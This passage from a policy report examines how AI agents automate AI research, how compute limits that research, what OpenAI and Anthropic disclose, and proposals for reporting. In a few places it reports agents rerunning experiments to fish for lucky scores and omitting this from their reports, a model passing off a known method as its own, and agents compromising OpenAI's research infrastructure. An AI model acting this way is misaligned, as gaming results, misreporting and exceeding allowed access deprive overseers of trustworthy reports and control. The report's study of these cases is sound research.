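- the response of capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 on an index of benchmark scores
- the response of research effort to more capable AI

The third number therefore has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the effect is getting stronger. A shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the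 effect again.

Nobody has yet produced a better estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of the same feedback loop, leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research.

Experiments inside companies could help estimate σ. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random computing budgets to see how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But a doubling may be too small to reveal much. In the formula above, doubling labour raises output to 1.33 times its original level if σ = 0.5 and 1.46 times if σ = 2, and few managers could judge that difference. With ten times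 the labour, output rises to 1.8 and 4.3 times its original level, respectively. A company could test a tenfold increase by adding AI agents to a project and holding its experiment budget fixed, which would be much easier than hiring ten times the staff.

### What regulators gain from seeing or steering compute

The more strongly compute limits progress, the more a regulator gains from knowing or influencing how much compute goes to experiments. Suppose labour has already grown a hundredfold, and the company then loses half of either its experiment compute or the compute that runs its agents.

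| Change | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experiment compute | falls 50% | falls 5% |
| Half the compute for running agents | falls 1% | falls 46% |

If experiments are the bottleneck, a company's experiment compute is a good guide to how fast its research can go. A regulator could use it to anticipate an acceleration, and a rule that limited this compute or moved some of it to safety research would have a real effect. If labour can easily replace experiments, experiment compute is a poor guide to the company's pace. The regulator would then have to look at internal inference, because the agents supplying the labour still need chips. As long as σ is unknown, it makes sense to ask for both figures. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems.

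If Davidson is right that a shortage of compute slows research only late in the acceleration, research could speed up severalfold while a company's experiment compute stays flat. A regulator who watched only that compute would miss the early part of the acceleration, and might learn of it only when the company's models improved unusually fast.

In all these models, the company's total matters more than the size of any one experiment. The EU normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP, which is 2,500 times the computing used in the work behind the Transformer. Model thresholds low enough to catch the next such experiment would also cover much of university research, and they wouldn't show how many experiments a company runs.

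## Controlled tests of AI agents that run experiments

Davidson argued that a shortage of chips would slow research only late in an acceleration, partly because better researchers learn more from each experiment. In 2026 several groups tested whether AI agents have this skill. They gave agents a research task and a fixed amount of computing, then compared the results with people's. The agents often matched or beat experts when they had a clear score to improve. They did much worse when they had to invent a method or judge the quality of a finding themselves.

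### Karpathy's overnight loop

The simplest case is Karpathy's autoresearch loop, in which each training run lasts five minutes. *Auto-research*, by the newsletter writer adlrocha, describes a session of ten and a half hours on one H100 that reduced the error by 2.82%. At twelve runs an hour, the agent had time for at most 126 runs. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters.

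Karpathy also left an agent to tune a small model for about two days. Towards AI reported that the agent found around 20 changes that still helped on a model with twice as many layers. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, making training about 1.12 times as efficient. Such gains may not carry over to other hardware or larger models. According to adlrocha, the five-minute limit pushes the agent towards settings that suit one particular GPU, and a model that trains in two hours is still tiny.

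The 576 runs that fit into two days on one H100 use 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each, or 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. This is less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws. A single H100 would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold. The 18,000 chips in the earlier example of 20,000 experiments could reach it in a little over five months, with no run longer than five minutes.

Karpathy expects large developers to have swarms of agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", according to Fortune (2026). Reflection AI's engineers did much the same by hand with their ladder of models.

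### Learning more from 40 GPU-hours

A five-minute run uses so little compute that an agent can try almost anything. Most research experiments use more, so it matters which ones a researcher picks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the skill of choosing experiments separately from programming. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code.

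Jaffe and Sherburn set eight tasks, which included selecting training data and fine-tuning a model, and allowed 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. They tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. They also hired 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

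Compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours ÷ model's GPU-hours, for the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. Results varied greatly between tasks, so the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any one model's figure.

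The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's final score, improved more slowly. It doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The recent jump is therefore mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times the experiment time. If it carried over to a company's research, the company would learn more than twice as much from the same GPU-hours, and a regulator who counted GPU-hours would see no change. But the tests ran one experiment at a time on one chip. A large company runs thousands side by side, and nobody has measured whether its agents would save as much at that scale.

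Agents may also be able to replace some experiments with reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, and it began to predict outcomes and list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, at 53% higher cost. This would be direct evidence that labour can substitute for experiment compute, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no gain.

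Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, who had concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. If the trend continues and applies to frontier research, a company with fully automated research would pass the tipping point for self-accelerating progress under most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of its research spending still went to people, the company would pass that point only under the higher values, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

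### Fixing known faults in small models

Anthropic's test of automated alignment researchers gave agents many more attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

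Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They took the geometric mean over three to five public benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. Across 1,601 methods, the agents found improvements for all ten problems, and these improvements held up on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

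For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per problem.

The study provides good evidence of how much agents can achieve by repeating cheap experiments. The agents mostly relied on known techniques, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy were variations on one approach. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their performance. About 150 half-hour runs per problem come to only 75 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $150, the same amount Anthropic paid its human researchers for one hour of work.

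### Asking for something new

Repetition did not produce new kinds of methods in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. They tuned or combined existing methods in 92% of their solutions and modified one in the other 8%, so a well-defined task with 40 GPU-hours may not require invention. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, some models did far better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method.

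In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training technique better than a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

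Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count. That fell to 15% after Epoch excluded improper gains and corrected for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even the remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. This suggests that agents also struggle to carry out a method even when they know it. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show how agents would do on easier or harder ones.

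*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two entire research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run models and additional GPU credit. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

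The papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashed machines and used hundreds of GPU-hours on real experiments, although nearly all the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the agents showed poor judgment. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, and one settled on an approach after five hours, though it had planned to explore for 42. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on.

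The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft either. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so more computing probably would not have helped. In a repeat of one question, GPT-5.6 Sol used up the $3,000 budget in just over two days, according to R&D World, but made nearly all the same mistakes.

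### Lucky runs and misleading reports

Training a model twice with the same settings gives slightly different scores, and some agents exploited this. In Epoch's test, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's report left them out. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, 26 of which were reruns of this kind.

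TasteVal found a related weakness that did not involve cheating. The best human experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A company that lets agents run thousands of experiments therefore needs people or reliable monitors to verify the findings. This checking is also research labour, and the need for it could slow automated research even when chips are plentiful.

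### How the budgets compare with the legal thresholds

Even the larger tests use very little compute by the standards of the law. OpenRSI, which is preparing a bigger benchmark, plans tasks of up to 20,864 H100-hours per run. The table converts each budget at the speed of an H100 with 40% utilisation. Epoch's summary doesn't name its chips, and reinforcement learning usually achieves lower utilisation, so some of the true figures are probably smaller.

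| Test | GPU-hours | FLOP | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, two days on one chip | 48 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 million |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, one attempt | 40 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 million |
| Chen and colleagues, all 1,601 methods | 800 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 88,000 |
| Owen and Bye, one agent | 3,000 | 4 × 10²¹ | 23,000 |
| OpenRSI, largest planned run | 20,864 | 3 × 10²² | 3,400 |

These are totals for whole projects, but the thresholds apply to single models, so the real gap is even larger. All of TasteVal's roughly 950 attempts by models used at most 5 × 10²² FLOP in total, half of what the EU normally requires before it treats one model as general-purpose.

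The table leaves out the computing that ran the agents, which cost more than the experiments in some tests. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. At $2.50 an hour, 40 hours of GPU time would account for $100 of that, and the rest paid for the agents. In a test by Vals AI with 24 hours on one H100, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $443, while the chip would have cost $60 at the same rate.

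Prices for using a model include the seller's margin, so these amounts don't convert neatly into FLOP. Still, they suggest that a record of experiments alone could miss much of the computing in a research loop when the experiments are this small. It would probably miss a smaller share with larger experiments. Each of the 20,000 experiments in the earlier example costs about $16,000, probably far more than the agent that runs it.

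### Clear scores and frontier models

Most of these tests gave the agents a fast and reliable score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when agents had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target on its benchmark of 25 research challenges.

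TasteVal also doesn't test whether models can pick a problem worth solving. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models had to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other humans agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

The failures in the open-ended tests matter more if progress at frontier companies depends on new questions and new kinds of methods. If most of it comes from improving clear measures, such as prediction error or training speed, agents can already do a lot of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development is of each kind. The tested agents worked mostly from public research, while a company's own agents could learn from years of unpublished experiments. A company's agents might do better than the tests suggest, or they might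 find that the easy improvements have already been made.

One small trial came closer to frontier training. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Sonnet had optimised for that audit, so the score is weak evidence of the model's alignment in general.

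Unlike most experiments, this kind of work changes a model the company may later release, so the compute used to fine-tune it on the winning data would count towards that model's total, but the amount would be negligible. Even at 10,000 tokens each, 2,400 examples make 24 million tokens, about a millionth of the text that Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam.

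## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about automation inside their laboratories

In the controlled tests, researchers held the task and the amount of computing constant. Inside a company, the models improve while the company buys more chips and its staff learn to use both. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI agents. The figures come from real frontier research, but the companies only observed what happened as agents spread and had no control group. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had warned in July that reporting of this kind is biased towards successes and hard to generalise from.

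### How OpenAI measures its agents' work

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the time its agents spend running and dividing by eight hours. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the total includes subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts by itself, and 3.1 workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours. A researcher could reach that total by running four agents for 6.2 hours each.

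Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that running time doesn't measure how much useful research the agents produce. An agent that watches a training run overnight could run for a full workday and do very little. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its data cover most but not all agent use.

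OpenAI's inference figures are more informative about computing. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at the API prices outside customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, $600 would rent 300 H100-hours, roughly what one of Hugging Face's usual tests uses. OpenAI doesn't give an average, but it must be at least $940 a day, since a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 and another four tenths use at least $600. Over 250 working days, that is at least $235,000 per researcher. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but internal inference on this scale is clearly not negligible.

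Researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew a lot over the same period, so agents may not account for all of the increase. This average could also fall while the total number of experiments rose, if agents allowed many more people to run one or two each.

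OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens into the six phases of Epoch AI's classification of AI research work: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, including noticeably more technical help and monitoring of runs. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments don't work.

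High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. This fits OpenAI's account that people set the priorities, though token counts are a poor measure of planning. Deciding to launch a thousand runs takes one sentence, while fixing the code for them might take a million tokens.

OpenAI used another agent to judge whether tasks succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These results leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which might well be the ones that needed the most judgment.

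The interventions matter because the EU exempts computing that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. If a person intervenes in most of the longer tasks, someone at OpenAI is probably still learning from many of the experiments, and the company could make a fair case that the exemption applies. That case weakens as interventions become rarer.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

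In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted one class of its models and later published what happened to its computing use. That account is the most useful evidence so far on how a rule aimed at a single model might affect a company's research.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company kept its largest planned run on hold after that, but continued smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

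On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities. It responded with restrictions specific to Astra, which researchers could then run only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

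These percentages are enough to work out how the chips were divided. If A is Astra's allocation before the restrictions and O is that of all other models, then:

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra therefore had about a quarter of the chips at the start. With the original total set to 100, the change looks like this:

| Models | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 | −59.2% |
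| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 | +17.2% |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3% |

Restrictions that cut one model's computing by more than half reduced the total by only about 2%. Chips are expensive and most can do many kinds of work, so researchers who can't use them for one model presumably run something else. OpenAI's own researchers have told the company this, and it expects compute under new controls to "naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

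OpenAI imposed the restrictions to keep a possibly dangerous model in a safer place, and moving the chips to other models was compatible with that. But the same measure would do much less for a regulator who wanted to slow a company's research. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, for instance, could suspend work on one frontier model, and the company could move the chips to experiments on smaller ones the same week. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much less the company learned from the replacement work, which GPU allocations don't show.

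The evidence is thin, though. It covers one company, one week and one type of work. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown that week, so computing for other models might have risen anyway. Most of Astra's computing between 20 July and 6 August had gone to testing safety and security improvements, so much of the drop may not have been in ordinary research. Chips could also have moved in from pretraining or other work outside the analysis, in which case that work shrank. OpenAI also chose these restrictions itself and could continue Astra work in the secure environments, so a company might react differently to a long legal ban.

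The July shutdown affected a service that many projects depended on, and total computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. A control on shared infrastructure may therefore reduce research computing, while a control on one model may only move it elsewhere. However, the July figures cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could have used the idle chips for something else.

Safeguards also use compute. Mink reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. A company that monitors its agents closely will therefore use more internal inference for the same amount of research.

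### Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude leads

Eleven days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90%. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured. Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI, and its own models did the rating.

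A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is too large to be noise, but the exact level is less certain. A model might overrate work by its own family, or mistake a long list of completed steps for leadership. Claude's share of the computing could also differ from its 26% share of the work. If Claude mostly leads routine tuning, it could be starting a large share of the experiments while people run the few big ones that use most of the chips.

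Anthropic's main internal research and engineering platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. If they ran around the clock, that would be 90,000 agent-workdays per day by OpenAI's method of counting. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything they shouldn't, or that the screening misses actions it should block.

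In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, and the share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

Those two shares also put a rough upper limit on a figure Anthropic hasn't published, the share of its research computing that goes to AI-run research. If safety was 12% of the computing for AI-run research but only 6% of all research computing, AI-run research can't have used more than about half of the total, even if people's own research included no safety work. If safety took 5% of the computing for people's research, AI-run research would have used about one seventh of the total. This assumes that Anthropic measured both shares on the same basis, and rounding alone could shift the limit by several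 points.

### What the code figures imply

Anthropic has also been publishing figures on code for longer than it has been measuring research. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024.

Producing eight times as much code raises research output less than eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models and found that in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. That result assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. As a simple illustration, if output depends equally on code and on everything else (σ = 1 in the earlier formula), eight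 times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8, when nothing else changes. Sixteen times the code multiplies it by four.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside organization, has checked some of this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

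According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

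A doubling is below the 2.8 from the code illustration, though the upper end of the interval just reaches that figure. If the gap is real, agents may be writing wordier code, or something else may be holding research back, and compute is an obvious candidate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

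Training compute is only part of R&D compute, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. The argument uses this formula:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling R&D compute alone by 37%. Doubling both doubles the pace. If Anthropic increased the two together, METR's 80% would overstate AI's contribution, because some of the gains would have come from extra chips. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. The distinction matters for policy even if Anthropic bought those chips because of AI, which would make AI a cause of the gain either way. If extra chips produced much of the gain, limits on R&D compute, which Tadepalli favours, would slow the acceleration.

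Settling this would take a record of Anthropic's R&D compute over time, which outsiders don't have. METR saw a lot of internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

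### Figures that no company publishes

The newest disclosures are about the models themselves. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both want to use such measures to help pace frontier development. A loss curve shows how good the pretrained models have become, but not how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms. It also leaves out reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published comparable figures on automation inside its laboratory.

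No laboratory seems to publish the total compute it uses for experiments. OpenAI reports a record number of experiments per experimenter, and Anthropic reports the share of research computing that went to safety, but neither figure can be converted into FLOP or GPU-hours. No company publishes how much of its experiment compute agents allocate without a person approving each run. The closest figure is Anthropic's 26%, which measures work rather than compute.

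The distribution of run sizes is also missing. A report of total compute alone wouldn't show whether a lab had carried out the 20,000 small experiments in the earlier example or 20 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, each of which would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The companies probably have most of this information already. OpenAI could break down its GPU allocation by class of model for a single week in August and publish the result within a month. OpenAI also thinks companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, but for now each company chooses which numbers to publish.

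## Proposals for reporting on automated AI research

Several organisations published proposals in 2026 for what AI companies should disclose about automated research. They agree that outsiders know too little, but disagree about whether the law should require companies to report and whether the public should see the figures.

In a January report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Toner and colleagues worry most about a scenario in which research speeds up enormously inside a company and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world. Outsiders learn about automated research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. Toner and colleagues want better evidence on general AI capabilities, performance in research tasks and how far automation has gone inside companies. They offer policymakers a range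 of options rather than a single reporting scheme.

In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. In June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law that gives priority to tracking recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

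In August, the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) made 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed the strictest scheme, which copies the quarterly and event-driven reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

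| Proposal | What companies would report | To whom | How often | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Computing by purpose, AI's role in major decisions and other metrics | Governments, in confidence, for the most sensitive | No fixed interval | Not specified |
| OpenAI | "Appropriate" RSI measurements, and how the company tracks RSI | A federal testing centre; the public, with redactions | Assessments are "periodic" | Assessments and public reports, yes |
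| IFP | Five categories of information, including research automation | Mostly the public | No fixed interval | Only for risk management, incidents and the rules models should follow |
| ARI | Share of computing spent on autonomous work, and the state of human review | A federal regulator, in confidence | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Yes |

### Ten times as many small experiments

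To compare the proposals, suppose a company's agents run 50,000 small experiments this quarter, up from 5,000 last quarter. The company has just finished a large training run and doesn't start another, so it has plenty of chips available. No model crosses a training-compute threshold.

Ten times as many experiments need ten times as much computing if they are as large as the old ones, but no more than before if the agents have learnt to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size. Either way, the agents do about ten times as much work. The percentages in this table are invented and cover the company's R&D compute and internal inference together.

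| Use of computing | Last quarter | This quarter, same size | This quarter, a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' experiments | 4% | 40% | 4% |
| Running the agents | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| People's experiments | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Everything else | 75% | 30% | 66% |

IFP wants companies to publish the ratio of compute for AI-designed experiments to compute for human-designed ones. If a company runs ten times as many AI-designed experiments at the same size, a ratio of 0.2 rises to 2. If each experiment also shrinks to a tenth of the compute, the ratio stays at 0.2 and a reader would conclude that nothing had happened. IFP also wants companies to report how often people review or intervene in each type of task delegated to AI. That figure would probably change in both cases, because a fixed number of people can't check ten times as many experiments.

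One metric from Chan and colleagues measures how a company divides its computing among purposes that include experiments and internal inference. The share for experiments would rise from 24% to 60% in the first case and stay at 24% in the second. The share for internal inference would rise from 1% to 10% in both, so it is the more reliable signal here. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with the computing that serves customers, to distinguish automation from ordinary growth.

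Another of their metrics is computing's share of R&D spending, which they call the capital share. It would miss both cases, because the company is using chips it already pays for. If computing normally accounted for two-thirds of R&D spending and the company had rented 45% more chips for the experiments, the share would have risen from 67% to 74%. But a 45% rise in chip prices would have had the same effect.

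ARI asks companies to report the share of compute devoted to autonomous work. If that includes running the agents, the figure rises from 5% to 50% in the first case and to 14% in the second. If it covers only the experiments, the second case again doesn't show up in the figure. But ARI also wants companies to report what share of the agents' outputs a person has examined. If staff check 500 experiments a quarter, that share falls from 10% to 1%, whatever the size of the experiments. Regulators worried about many small experiments should probably require a figure like this, which depends on the number of experiments.

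It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI's proposal would reveal the increase, because the company doesn't name any measurements.

### How soon anyone would know

ARI is the only one of these groups to propose a fixed schedule, though it leaves the filing deadline to regulators. If they allowed 45 days after the end of each quarter, the government might not learn of an increase until about four and a half months after it began. That is a long delay, given that Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled every three months.

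The material-change filing could be much faster. If managers noticed the increase in the third week of the quarter and considered it material, the government would hear about it by the fourth week. But the blueprint doesn't define a material change in automation, so the company could argue that its agents were only doing more of what they already did, and wait for the quarterly report.

OpenAI's blueprint would have companies send their RSI measurements to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre. Assessors certified by CAISI would check the measurements periodically, but OpenAI doesn't suggest an interval. OpenAI also wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but this wouldn't help with automated research experiments because a company running them isn't releasing anything.

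A company following IFP's recommendations could publish the figures within weeks, as OpenAI did with its GPU allocations for August, or never publish them. IFP also wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside frontier companies, where they could follow major research projects and the internal use of models. This could be faster than any filing, since someone with access to the company's job queue might notice the increase within days, depending on what the company lets them see.

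Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened. Another of their metrics, a list of what agents may do without human approval, might give earlier warning. A company that wants its agents to run ten times as many experiments may first have to let them start runs on their own, and the list would show that change before the experiments began. But the list can differ from actual practice, for example if staff approve every request without reading it. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies keep such a list, though they don't include it among the metrics they consider most promising for reports to governments.

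ARI's scheme applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would not have to report anything, however many experiments its agents ran. ARI wants regulators to review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. That could cover a company with a very capable model and a small final training run.

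### Voluntary or compulsory

IFP considers a company's automation activities a matter of "extraordinary public interest" but opposes a legal duty to disclose them. It would instead rely on employees to press their managers for openness, and on industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to make disclosure normal again. Companies have been open before, as when OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020 and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

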